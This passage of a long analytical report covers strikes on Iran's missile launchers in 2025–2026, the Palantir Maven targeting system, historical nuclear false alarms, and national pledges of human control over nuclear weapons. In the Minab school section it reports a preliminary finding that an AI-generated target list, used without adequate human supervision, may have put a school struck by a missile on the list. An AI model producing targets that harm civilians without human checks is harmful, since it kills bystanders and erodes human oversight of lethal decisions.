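Israel did much better against Iran's missile launchers 34 years later. On 16 June 2025, the fourth day of a twelve-day war, Israel's military (IDF, 2025) announced that it had destroyed 120 launchers, a third of Iran's total. Later claims were higher. JNS's *Iran's missile arsenal already approaching pre-June levels* gives the Israeli Foreign Ministry's figure as roughly 250, while The Jerusalem Post reports that some senior military sources put the losses at two-thirds of the force and others at about half.

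Israel's campaign against Iran began with a surprise attack by some 200 fighter aircraft on more than 100 targets, including air defences and senior commanders. Armed drones then constantly watched the relevant parts of Iran and hit some launchers shortly before they could fire. *Rising Lion's Air Offensive* (Foreign Policy Research Institute, 2026) reports that Israel lost no crewed aircraft. CSIS also credits years of intelligence work, during which Israel infiltrated Iran's military and smuggled attack drones into the country. Iran's first two waves of retaliation contained 150 missiles, but later waves only tens.

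The Israeli figures are hard to reconcile with Israel's later estimate that Iran had about 470 launchers when the next war began in February 2026. If 120 launchers were a third of the force, Iran started with about 360, and losing 250 would have left it with 110. It would then have had to build, buy or repair about 360 launchers in eight months, as many as it had originally. That is possible, since Iran's missile stockpile grew quickly over the same period, but Israel may also have overestimated the losses or underestimated the original force.

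### How many launchers Iran lost in 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026 and reached a ceasefire on 7 April. The newsletter article *Race to the Bottom* (missilematters, 2026) reports that by 4 March the Israeli air force claimed to have put more than 300 Iranian missile launchers out of action. A week later, the Israeli chief of staff said Iran had lost roughly two-thirds of its launchers (Vilches Arguello, 2026, *Iran Has One-Third of Its Missile Launchers Left, IDF Assesses*).

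Progress then nearly stopped. Bloomberg's *Iran's Missile Launcher Arsenal Holds Steady Despite Strikes* (2026) reported on 12 March that the Israeli estimate had barely moved from 60 percent the week before, despite constant air strikes. At the end of the campaign, Israel counted about 330 of the 470 launchers as destroyed or disabled, only slightly more than it had claimed in the first week. Israel's counts were also uncertain. In mid-March, two senior Israeli military sources gave The Jerusalem Post figures of 75 percent and 60 percent within days of each other, a difference of about 70 launchers.

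In early April, Britzky, Bertrand and colleagues reported for CNN in *US intelligence assesses Iran maintains significant missile launching capability, sources say* that American intelligence believed roughly half of Iran's launchers were intact. Israeli officials told them that only 20 to 25 percent were operational.

Much of this disagreement was about which launchers to count. Israel's count of remaining launchers left out those its strikes had trapped in caves and tunnels, while the American count may have included them. Chomsky, in *U.S. officials say Iran retains significant military capability despite heavy losses*, divides Israel's 330 into more than 230 destroyed launchers and around 100 trapped ones. That would leave about 140 ready for use, or 30 percent of the force. Adding the trapped launchers raises the total to 240, or 51 percent, which matches the American estimate.

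Later American estimates are harder to explain this way. In early May, a US official put the surviving share at about 75 percent, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. intelligence says Iran can outlast Trump’s Hormuz blockade for months* (2026). A few days later, The Irish Times' *US intelligence shows Iran retains substantial missile capabilities* (2026), a reprinted New York Times article, gave a figure of about 70 percent. If those percentages refer to the same 470 launchers, Iran had permanently lost only 120 to 140, rather than over 230. Digging out the trapped launchers cannot explain the difference, because the total of 240 already includes them.

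Iran may have repaired some of the launchers that Israel counted as destroyed, or they may have been decoys. Pilots have made this kind of mistake since 1991. In the 1999 Kosovo war, NATO claimed to have destroyed about a third of Serbia's armour, but its own analysts later found fewer than 20 destroyed tanks. The two governments may also have been counting different weapons. Israel's statements mainly concerned missiles that could reach Israel, but Iran also had many short-range missiles that it fired at Gulf countries. The public figures are not detailed enough to show how much each explanation matters.

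Iran also recovered quickly. By May, it had regained at least partial access to about 90 percent of its underground missile facilities. American commanders had often sealed the entrances instead of destroying what was inside, because they were saving scarce bunker-busting bombs for possible wars with North Korea or China.

By August, Israeli officials were revising their assessments because Iran had resumed weapons production much faster than they expected (Weiss, *Israeli defense officials ‘shocked’ by speed of Iran’s military recovery*, 2026). In October, *Iran has 2,000 ballistic missiles, is working to rebuild terror proxies* (World Israel News, 2026) reported that Iran had restored a significant portion of its launchers, though Israeli intelligence did not know how many Iran could use immediately. In November, the United States estimated that Iran had 1,500 to 2,500 missiles, but officials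 told the Wall Street Journal that they had low confidence in the estimate because the missiles were so hard to track (Asharq Al-Awsat, *US Intel Says Iran Still Has 2,500 Missiles*, 2026).

Iran's missile fire fell by about 90 percent within days of the war's start. If half of the launchers survived, the loss of the other half cannot explain the whole drop. Strikes on commanders had made large attacks harder to coordinate, and Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment told Bloomberg that Iran might be firing less to preserve its launchers.

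Even by the most favourable Israeli estimate, the bombing of Iran fell far short of what a disarming strike would need to achieve. If only 20 percent of the 470 launchers were still operational in early April, Iran had 94 left after five weeks.

### How the attackers found the launchers

The biggest change since 1991 was that drones could stay above Iran's missile bases. *The hunt for Iran's ballistic missile crews* (2026), a Financial Times article reprinted in the Irish Times, reports that crews prepared their missiles inside mountain tunnels, then drove out to fire. Because Iran's air defences had largely failed, drones were often already overhead and could hit a launcher as it emerged.

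A crew that got away needed as little as 10 minutes to fire from a prepared launch site, but up to 30 minutes more on a roadside or in a field. When the missile took off, satellites detected its heat and sent its launch position to drones, aircraft or missile units. The crew then had to hide a vehicle up to 20 metres long. Iran scattered some launchers among barns, thickets and bridges, but lorries had to bring them new missiles, which gave the attackers clues. The attackers also blocked some tunnel entrances so that crews had to use the few that drones were watching.

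missilematters attributes the success largely to these drones and to pre-war intelligence about bases and the routes that launchers would take out of them. Analysts disagree about how safe the skies were. secretaryrofdefenserock argues that Iran's remaining air defences still threatened slow drones, and that there were nowhere near enough of the large American ones to watch the whole country. Iran is about three times the size of France. In one case, a missile crew emerged from a water facility that had been quiet for most of the first three weeks of the war.

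### What the Maven system did

The American AI system was the Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, traces it to Project Maven, a Pentagon project that began in 2017 by using image recognition to search drone footage for militant hideouts. By 2026 it did much more:

1. It combined satellite and drone images, radar signals, intercepted communications and other data into a single picture of the battlefield.
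2. It helped officers list possible targets and rank them by importance.
3. It identified the unit best placed to attack each target, and suggested a route and weapons.
4. After an attack, it could review damage reports and produce a new list within minutes.

Officers could do all this by clicking on a screen, whereas before they had needed eight or nine separate systems. Since late 2024, Maven had also included Anthropic's large language model Claude, so it combined narrow image recognition with a much broader model.

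The White House counted more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. Newsweek reported in November that Maven had helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in one 24-hour period. These figures suggest that software helped the US military plan strikes very quickly, but they don't show how many launchers the software found that human analysts would have missed.

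This Is Beirut's *Has Iran Been Militarily Exposed?* cites unnamed specialists who say that AI-assisted analysis, along with better satellites and airborne sensors, has greatly shortened the time between detecting a target and striking it. Faster strikes would have mattered in 1991, when an Iraqi missile crew could set up, fire and start driving away before an aircraft arrived. But an armed drone overhead avoids much of the same delay, because it can attack targets it detects.

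AI was probably useful but not decisive. The pattern of losses suggests that air superiority and human intelligence were the main causes. The attackers did best in the first days, when they knew where many launchers were, and then made little progress. Faster targeting could not destroy launchers buried under rock. However, air superiority depended partly on good targeting, and the White House's total includes 1,500 air-defence targets. If Maven helped the United States strike these sooner, it also indirectly helped the drones that later found the launchers.

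### The strike on the school in Minab

On the first day of the war, an American cruise missile struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' elementary school in the Iranian town of Minab. Klare puts the death toll at more than 170, most of them children, and Newsweek reported that about 120 children were killed.

Accounts of the cause differ. The school had once been part of a military base. According to Klare, a preliminary assessment by US Central Command found that American intelligence maps did not show that it had been converted to civilian use, and that the site had ended up on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. But officials told the New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake, and blamed "human error in wartime". Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. The Pentagon had not published its findings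 by late November.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Someone failed to update a map, and software that relied on the map could have put the school on a target list even if it worked as designed. The important question is whether an officer with more time, or less trust in the list, would have noticed the mistake. Outdated maps caused disasters long before AI, so the error may have had nothing to do with Maven. But if a system proposes targets faster than people can check them, more of these errors will get through. In a war with a nuclear-armed country, such a mistake could lead the attacker to strike a nuclear command post it had meant to avoid.

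### Ukraine's attack on Russian bombers

Iran's launchers carried conventional missiles, but in June 2025 Ukraine attacked part of Russia's nuclear force. Ukraine's security service spent 18 months planning the attack, Operation Spider Web. It hid small attack drones in cargo trucks and launched them from inside Russia. CSIS reports that the drones hit 40 aircraft, including nuclear-capable Tu-95 and Tu-22M3 bombers. Because few of Russia's bombers are ready to fly at any given time, experts estimated that the attack might have damaged or destroyed up to 70 percent of Russia's operational strategic bombers.

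A country without nuclear weapons had therefore used cheap conventional drones to damage a nuclear power's forces. Warning systems built to detect intercontinental missiles would be little help against drones launched from a nearby lorry. CSIS points out that American bombers also lack adequate protection against such attacks.

The bombers were parked at known bases, and Ukraine's main achievement was smuggling the drones close to them, so the attack does not show that AI can find hidden forces. Russia's submarines and land-based missiles were untouched, so Russia could still retaliate, and it did not respond with nuclear weapons. The danger of escalation would have been much greater if the drones had threatened most of Russia's nuclear force.

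### Whether this would work against a nuclear power

Several of the advantages that the United States and Israel had over Iran would disappear in a war with China or Russia. Both countries have stronger air defences. The United States would need air superiority to keep drones waiting above a launcher's hiding place, and CSIS warns that it could not count on this over China. China is almost six times the size of Iran, and Russia more than ten times. The engineering studies found that tracking launchers without aircraft overhead would take very large numbers of satellites, and both countries could use decoys and jamming against the satellites.

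Iran also had to expose its launchers repeatedly. It was fighting a long conventional war, so crews had to leave their tunnels, fire, hide and reload, and each step gave the attackers another chance to find them. A nuclear force may need to fire only once. Detecting a launcher by the heat of its missile can help attackers destroy it before it fires again, but that is too late if the first missile carried a nuclear warhead.

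Failure against a nuclear-armed opponent would also have far worse consequences. Iran fired more than 500 ballistic missiles at Israel during the twelve-day war in 2025, and Israel survived. Iran still had launchers after weeks of bombing, and just a few would be enough for a nuclear-armed opponent to cause a catastrophe.

However, a government that wanted to disarm a nuclear rival would try much harder than the United States did in Iran. It would have little reason to save its best bombs for a later war, and it could use nuclear weapons, which do not need to hit a launcher directly. It might also spend years infiltrating its rival's missile force, as Israel did in Iran. CSIS cites an argument by Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green that the Scud hunt was a poor guide to such an attack because the intelligence effort and the stakes were so different. The Gulf War's air commanders considered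 Scuds a nuisance and entered the war with no plan to hunt mobile launchers.

Trapping launchers would also be more useful in a nuclear attack. Iran had weeks to dig out its tunnels, so it made sense for the United States to count buried launchers as survivors. In a nuclear first strike, an attacker might need to block the tunnels for only a few hours while it sent more warheads. Israel's way of counting would then be more relevant, although the attacker would still have to deal with every launcher outside the tunnels.

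On balance, the campaigns against Iran make it more plausible that an attacker could destroy many of a nuclear power's launchers, but not that it could destroy nearly all of them at once. The prospect of losing many launchers is still enough to worry a country with a small arsenal. CSIS expects China to become even more suspicious of new American precision weapons after Israel's 2025 campaign.

The campaigns also revealed two dangers that exist whether or not an attack succeeds, the first of which is overconfidence. On 9 March, President Trump said that Iran's missiles were "down to a scatter". Two months later, American intelligence concluded that Iran still had about 70 percent of its stockpile. A leader who was equally wrong about a nuclear rival's launchers might order a first strike, believing the rival could barely retaliate.

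The other danger is that the defender loses control of its own weapons. According to missilematters, as attacks disrupted Iran's command system, Iran probably had to rely on small units that had advance authority to fire and sometimes acted on their own initiative. Iranian crews had trained to operate this way. If a nuclear-armed government prepared for attacks on its commanders by giving small units the same authority, a few soldiers who had lost contact with their leaders could start a nuclear war.

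## The record of false alarms and automated systems

Nuclear-armed states also use computers to watch for missiles in flight. These warning systems produced false alarms long before they used machine learning. In October 1960, an American radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon and generated a report of a missile attack, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents.

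The number of such alarms depends on what counts as one. President Carter's national security adviser, Brzezinski (1978), told him in *Questions From Your NMCC Visit* that there had been seven since 1960. Two senators, Hart and Goldwater (1980), found in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* that American officers had held 147 conference calls in 18 months about detections of possible threats to North America.

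Four times in 1979 and 1980, officers moved to the next level, a "threat assessment conference" with more senior commanders. A falling piece of rocket and a Soviet training launch set off two of those alarms, and the other two began inside American computers.

### The simulated attack of 1979

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD showed 1,400 Soviet missiles approaching, according to the National Security Archive. NORAD is the US-Canadian command that collects data from warning satellites and radars. The warning also reached the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command, which controlled American bombers and land-based missiles.

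The attack shown on NORAD's displays was a simulation. In *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, Wright (2015) writes that a technician had loaded a training tape by mistake. The National Security Archive calls this explanation a distortion. In its account, NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated an attack, and the simulation somehow reached the live displays. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that the exact failure could not be reproduced.

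Officers found the error by checking the sensors. *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979), a set of memos for Carter, reports that people at the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command noticed anomalies within a minute because they received some satellite and radar data directly. The NORAD display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles, but the radars that should have seen them detected nothing. The memos say officers judged the alarm false in less than six minutes, while the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* says eight.

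By then, at least ten fighter aircraft had taken off, along with the president's flying command post, which left without him. Accounts differ on whether the nuclear forces went on higher alert. Wright says that missile crews did and that bomber crews went to their planes, but Harold Brown, the defence secretary, assured Carter that no nuclear forces had raised their alert level. Brown had access to the military's records, but he also had a reason to reassure the president.

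Wright also credits luck. Relations with the Soviet Union were fairly calm that day, so officers were sceptical from the start. Relations became much worse the following month, when Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan. If the radars had detected an unrelated missile launch, the simulation would have been harder to dismiss.

### A 46-cent chip

At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a display at Strategic Air Command showed two missiles coming from submarines. Eighteen seconds later it showed 200. The duty controller ordered bomber crews to board their planes and start the engines so they could escape if the attack was real. NORAD told Strategic Air Command that it had no sign of a launch. The display cleared, then showed land-based missiles. Later, the Pentagon's screens also showed an attack.

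Hart and Goldwater report that every command post concluded within minutes that the data were wrong, for three reasons:

1. The satellites and radars had detected no missiles.
2. The numbers did not follow any pattern that a real attack would produce.
3. Different command posts were seeing very different attacks.

Even so, the alert lasted about half an hour. A Pentagon officer called a threat assessment conference to make sure everyone knew there was no threat, but the conference triggered precautions of its own. The Pacific Command's flying command post took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed there was no attack.

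The error came from a message that NORAD constantly sent to the other command posts to check that the lines worked. The message had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros in place of the number of missiles, and a faulty 46-cent chip randomly changed some of the zeros to twos. Nobody at NORAD could see what the computer was sending. On 6 June, while engineers were trying to reproduce the fault, it happened again, and bomber crews started their engines a second time. Brown later told Carter that NORAD could not get the suspected chip to fail again in tests.

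By Brzezinski's account, one of these alarms woke him at three in the morning, when his military assistant called to report about 250 Soviet missiles. The assistant then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was about to call Carter when he learned in a third call that other warning systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive's 2012 collection dates this to November 1979, while Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980. The hour and the repeated twos in 2,200 both fit June better.

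Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had in no way been close to unleashing nuclear war. But *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, says that the false warnings "nearly caused an international crisis", and a GAO witness told Congress in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions".

Starting a bomber's engines is far from launching a nuclear attack, but Soviet officers might have seen the bombers preparing and raised their own alert level. When journalists asked about such a chain reaction, an American defence official could only hope that the Soviet Union had equally good safeguards. Leonid Brezhnev had written to Carter after the 1979 alarm that there should be no errors in such matters, but the US government had dismissed his message as "inaccurate and unacceptable".

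### Petrov and the sunlit clouds

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of a bunker near Moscow where staff checked warnings from new Soviet satellites. The system reported that the United States had launched a missile, then four more.

Petrov judged the alarm false. According to *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000), his main reason was that nobody would start a nuclear war with just five missiles. He also distrusted the new satellites. Physics Today reports that ground-based radar, which would have picked up real missiles a few minutes later, showed nothing unusual.

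Forden and colleagues think sunlight caused the alarm. The satellite viewed American missile fields at a shallow angle, which normally helped the atmosphere absorb reflected sunlight. Near the autumn equinox, however, the sun lined up with the satellite and a missile base in Montana, and high clouds probably reflected sunlight into the satellite's heat sensors. The reflections looked like burning rocket engines. The Soviet Union later added a satellite that watched the same fields from another angle.

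Horowitz probably overstates the danger in thinking that nuclear war could easily have followed if Petrov had trusted the machine. Petrov could not launch anything, and the computer may already have sent the alarm to the General Staff automatically. Soviet plans generally called for retaliating only after nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet territory, though a warning could lead commanders to prepare their forces. Several more people would probably have had to make mistakes before anyone fired a missile. But Petrov could not be sure of that, and it still took courage to contradict the computer.

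His main argument worked only because the false attack was so small. It would not have helped in the American alarm of 1979, when screens showed the kind of massive attack that officers had trained to expect. They needed independent sensors to expose that error.

### RYaN

The Soviet intelligence programme RYaN, named after the Russian words for a nuclear missile attack, fed suspicion for years. In a 1981 speech published by the National Security Archive (2018), KGB head Yuri Andropov said its main objective was not to miss an enemy's preparations for a nuclear strike. KGB officers abroad had to look for signs such as lights burning late in government offices or unusual activity at blood banks.

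The effort included a computer model, and most of the public information about it comes from a 1990 report by an advisory board to the US president, declassified in 2015. The model reportedly used about 40,000 military, political and economic factors to compare Soviet power with American power, which was fixed at 100. The KGB considered the Soviet Union safe at 60 or above, but by 1984 the Soviet score had fallen to about 45. The score measured how tempting a first strike might look to the United States and did not estimate the likelihood of one.

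People did a poor job of checking what went into RYaN. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for Britain, said his colleagues sent Moscow alarming reports they did not believe, because Moscow had asked for them. Leaders in Moscow could then take these reports as evidence that their fears were justified.

In November 1983, NATO practised using nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer. Jones and Hoffman report in *Newly Released Documents Shed Light on 1983 Nuclear War Scare with Soviets* that the Soviet Union put aircraft in East Germany on 24-hour alert, loaded with nuclear bombs. General Leonard Perroots, an American intelligence officer in Europe, noticed unusual Soviet activity but advised against raising the alert level of American forces. The exercise ended and the tension eased. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board considered Perroots's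 advice lucky, because he did not know how worried Soviet leaders were.

No public evidence shows that RYaN's score led to the alert. Soviet leaders had other reasons to be afraid, including the new American missiles about to arrive in Europe. RYaN is better evidence that a computer can make people's suspicions look objective than that a computer nearly started a war.

### Perimeter

The Soviet Union also built Perimeter, often called the "dead hand", a system for retaliating if an attack killed the country's leaders. Most accounts describe it as only partly automatic, though it is sometimes described as a machine that could start a nuclear war by itself. Machines looked for signs of nuclear explosions and checked whether the General Staff was still in contact. If there had been an attack and the General Staff did not answer, authority to launch would pass to a few officers in a deep bunker.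 If they decided to act, they would fire special rockets that transmitted launch orders to the surviving missiles.

The machines therefore handled detection, the transfer of authority and delivery of the order, while officers made the final decision. But the officers would have had no contact with their leaders and little information beyond what the machines gave them. The United States also automated some of these steps. Horowitz notes that a person had to activate the US system for sending launch orders, which then delivered them automatically.

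Accounts conflict on how Perimeter worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. Soviet planners considered a fully automatic version but, by most accounts, rejected it. Bruce Blair, an American expert on nuclear command, was uneasy that Perimeter combined so much automation with so few people.

Perimeter could also have made a mistaken launch less likely. Leaders who believed that their country could retaliate even after their deaths had less reason to fire on an uncertain warning. This benefit depended on the sensors not registering another disaster as a nuclear attack, and on the officers in the bunker being willing to doubt the readings.

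### The flash crash

In the nuclear cases, people had at least a few minutes to catch a machine's mistake, but automated systems in the stock market have reacted to each other much faster. According to a joint investigation by two US regulators, an investment firm used a program on 6 May 2010 to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, that track the S&P 500 share index. The program aimed to keep its sales at 9 percent of the market's recent trading volume, whatever the price.

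High-speed trading programs bought many of the contracts, then began selling them, often to each other. This raised the trading volume, so the first program sold faster. In one 14-second period, high-speed traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings rose by only about 200. The price fell by more than 5 percent in under five minutes. As buyers withdrew from the wider market, some shares sold for a cent and others for $100,000.

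An automatic safeguard then stopped trading in the contracts for five seconds. Buyers returned, most prices recovered within about 20 minutes, and the exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades. Experts still disagree about the causes. A British trader, Navinder Sarao, later pleaded guilty to placing fake orders to mislead other traders, and prosecutors said his orders had contributed to the crash.

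Paul Scharre, who writes about autonomous weapons, has warned of a similar "flash war". One country's drones might be programmed to fire at anything that tracks them with radar, and another's to track anything that comes close. Each rule might look reasonable to its designers, but together they would start a battle. Rival militaries keep such rules secret, so nobody could test them together in advance.

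In some ways, a flash war would be worse than a flash crash. The exchange could halt all trading at once, but no authority can pause two armies, and nobody can cancel a missile strike afterwards. However, trading programs all respond to the same prices many times a second, while drones have to travel, find each other and reload. Nuclear weapons also generally need a human order. The flash crash is therefore a better guide to cyberattacks or drone clashes than to a sudden nuclear war. A drone clash could still leave leaders facing a deadly crisis before they understood how it began.

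### What machine learning would change

A warning program that learns from data would have plenty of examples of harmless events. American officers held 1,544 routine conferences in 1979 about sensor readings and changes to the sensors, and Forden and colleagues write that Russia had collected more than 15 years of data on natural phenomena by 2000. A program could learn from such records what sunlight on clouds looks like. Reducing the number of false alarms would matter far more than detecting a slightly larger share of real attacks, as the earlier calculation showed.

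The examples of attacks, however, would have to come from simulations. A program trained on them might have been especially likely to mistake the 1979 alarm for a real attack, because that alarm also came from a simulated attack.

An opponent could also deliberately feed the system false data. This could cause a false alarm, but Hart and Goldwater also asked whether officers busy tracing stray data could still deal with a real attack that followed it. A program that learned to dismiss odd signals might also fail to respond to a real attack.

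Machine learning could also make errors harder to notice. In 1980, officers could see that the numbers made no sense and that the screens didn't match. A program that combined all the data into one confident assessment might hide both clues. Shanahan warns that errors could spread between connected AI systems, and that stress would make automation bias worse. Horowitz adds that a government which trusted its software completely might employ fewer watch officers, or none, so there might be nobody to judge an alarm false, as Petrov did.

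Software would help mainly by giving leaders more time. Horowitz argues that recognising a launch sooner would let them think more slowly and carefully. If software had exposed the 1979 error in one minute instead of six, leaders would have gained five minutes, which is a lot when a president may have less than ten to decide. But software cannot speed up every check, because missiles come within range of some radars only several minutes after satellites detect them.

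AI would probably be most useful as an additional check on an alarm, with officers still receiving data directly from separate sensors. It would be much more dangerous if officers received only a single AI verdict instead of that data.

### Whether accidents are unavoidable

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that serious accidents are unavoidable in some systems, however careful the operators are. The parts of these systems interact in ways nobody expected, and they are tightly coupled, meaning that one failure leads to the next before anyone can intervene. Extra safety devices can increase the risk by adding more parts that interact.

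Scott Sagan applied this theory to nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). The alarms of 1979 and 1980 fit it well, since one began with a test and the other with a message meant to check the communication lines. Sagan thought officials learned too little because they preferred to blame a cheap chip or a wrong tape rather than the design of the whole system.

Horowitz gives reasons to be more confident in the military. Armed forces want their weapons to work, test them strictly, and dislike giving up control over them. Leaders also want to keep their options open in a crisis. The difficulty of testing AI thoroughly is already a major obstacle to its adoption by the US military.

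There is some evidence that the military learned from these alarms. NORAD launched fighters in November 1979 but not in June 1980. It later changed the format of its test messages, added a screen that showed what it was sending, and built a separate test centre for $16 million. Strategic Air Command told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's warnings with data directly from the sensors before alerting bomber crews. Blair wrote that warning failures continued after 1980 but did not lead to alerts. GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* also found that false events continued.

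However, a military may want a safe system and still fail to build one. NORAD officials had asked for a separate test computer before the 1979 alarm but were refused for lack of money. GAO also found that the military had made NORAD use standard computers that could not meet its needs.

Perrow and Sagan were right that errors would continue, but none led to a launch, which fits the more optimistic view. This may be partly because nuclear forces were less tightly coupled than they could have been. A false alarm had to pass through several people, over a few minutes, before it could cause a launch. AI that removed those people or that delay would make the system more like the ones Perrow feared.

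### The near misses nobody has disclosed

Governments have disclosed only some of their false alarms. Johnson's Russia List's *Nuclear Near Miss* notes that the Petrov incident stayed secret until the early 1990s, and that documents published in 2012 first revealed a false alert from May 1980 to the public. Before June 1980, NORAD kept no records of false messages caused by faulty computers or communications equipment, although its officials thought such messages occurred two or three times a year. Most other nuclear-armed states have disclosed far less than the United States.

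Some false alarms missing from the record may have been worse than the famous ones. Sagan found that during the Cuban missile crisis, radar operators in New Jersey reported that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Florida. Someone was running a test tape just as a satellite came over the horizon. The incident remained almost unknown for decades.

Publicity can also distort the record in the other direction, because a story about one person saving the world is more appealing than one about a routine check. In an interview quoted by Russia Matters, Petrov said that foreigners tended to exaggerate his heroism.

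Every known false alarm ended without a nuclear launch, but that is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If there had been ten serious alarms, each with a 25 percent chance of causing a nuclear war, the chance of avoiding war would still have been about 6 percent. With 100 alarms at 2 percent each, it would have been about 13 percent. The record makes very high risks unlikely, but it is not enough to determine whether the average serious alarm had a 2 percent or a 0.1 percent chance of ending in nuclear war.

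## What nuclear-armed states have declared and built

Governments are more open about their nuclear policies than about their false alarms, and satellites can photograph many of the weapons they build. But promises are easy to make, and analysts cannot tell from a photograph of a new silo why a government dug it.

### Promises to keep people in control

In August 2022, the United States, Britain and France jointly promised to maintain human control over "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. President Biden and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, affirmed a narrower version in November 2024. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have now made some promise of this kind, according to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026).

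The wording varies a lot. These are the main promises in the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*:

| Country | Date | What people will control |
|---|---|---|
| United States | May 2026 | Informing and executing the president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons |
| Britain | June 2022 | Its nuclear weapons, through "human political control" |
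| France | August 2022 | Critical actions in informing and executing decisions to use nuclear weapons |
| Russia | 2026 | The nuclear field in general, where human judgement plays a "decisive role" |
| China | November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
| India | February 2026 | Decisions regarding nuclear weapons |
| Pakistan | Undated reply to a UN resolution | Decisions to use nuclear weapons (a principle Pakistan "supports") |

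All seven promises cover the decision to launch. The joint promise by the United States, Britain and France also covers the steps that inform that decision, such as warning and analysis, and Pakistan endorsed nearly the same wording at a 2024 summit on military AI. But that wording applies only to "critical" actions, and each government can decide for itself which actions are critical. The Trump administration's 2026 version leaves out "critical" and adds "in all cases", so its wording is stricter.

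It is still unclear what the American promise requires of a warning system. In 2012, the Pentagon defined a weapon with a human "in the loop" as one that needs a person to select specific targets and authorise the attack. A person "on the loop" can stop an automated attack but does not have to approve it. These definitions make sense for weapons but are hard to apply to a warning system, which does not attack anything.

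Suppose one program reports incoming missiles, a language model summarises the evidence, and another program drafts three responses. Officers pass all this to the president, who picks a response. This process could satisfy every promise in the table, even if the attack was not real and the best response was missing from the list. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group, describes a false warning from AI as the worst case. It calls the promises a step in the right direction but says much more remains to be done.

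Other governments would also struggle to check whether a country was keeping its promise. The satellite images they use to count silos would not show whether an officer or a program judged a radar reading. Inspectors would need the country's permission to examine the software, the inspection might reveal weaknesses to an enemy, and the country could change the software after they left. Inspectors also could not measure how far an officer would defer to a program in a real crisis. As of July 2026, the Arms Control Association knew of no active discussions among the major nuclear-armed states about how to enforce the principle.

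The promises are still fairly believable, because leaders rarely want to give up control over nuclear weapons. In the United States, Congress has also written a version into law, and two very different administrations have endorsed the principle. But the promises are less useful as evidence of restraint, because governments have mostly agreed not to do something they did not want to do. They remain free to use AI for warning, analysis and planning, where it is much more tempting.

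Russia has objected to several terms that might make a promise of human control more precise. In a 2024 comment to the United Nations, it opposed using "meaningful human control" in international agreements because the phrase has no clear legal definition. That objection is reasonable, but Russia also rejected "predictability", "reliability" and "explainability". Without these terms, diplomats would have few words for describing what human control requires.

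### The votes at the United Nations

In December 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command. In its first paragraph, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), the Assembly demands human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems until countries have eliminated all nuclear weapons.

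The vote on the resolution was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. A United Nations press release lists the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea among the nine opponents. China voted neither for nor against it. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) reports that all the nuclear-weapon states either opposed the resolution or abstained.

Four of the opponents had therefore made promises of their own. Their votes don't necessarily contradict those promises, because the resolution concerns whole systems, including sensors and communications, while most of the national promises concern decisions. The votes do suggest that these governments prefer to set their own terms. The United States and Russia also opposed a broader resolution on military AI, which passed a UN committee by 166 votes to 5, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S.,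 Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

At an early December 2026 conference on the treaty that bans nuclear weapons, 75 countries that are committed to abolishing them called for full human control over the weapons. None of the nine nuclear-armed states attended, according to ETV Bharat's *అణ్వాయుధాలు ఏఐ నియంత్రణలో వద్దు* (2026), a news report in Telugu. Five of the nine belong to the older Non-Proliferation Treaty, but its members failed to reach consensus at their review conference in May, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026).

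### What the US–China talks of 2026 produced

The United States and China held official talks on AI in May 2024 and then none for more than two years. When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to resume them (Xiao, 2026, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*). The White House also described a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". Liu, in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compared the two governments' accounts of the meeting and concluded that they meant different things by stability. The phrase is therefore poor evidence of an agreement about nuclear forces.

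In Washington in September, Trump and Xi went further, agreeing to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and to sign a memorandum on preventing military crises. But Trump also said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that it was at least a year ahead of China, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. On 10 November, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the two countries to share their methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

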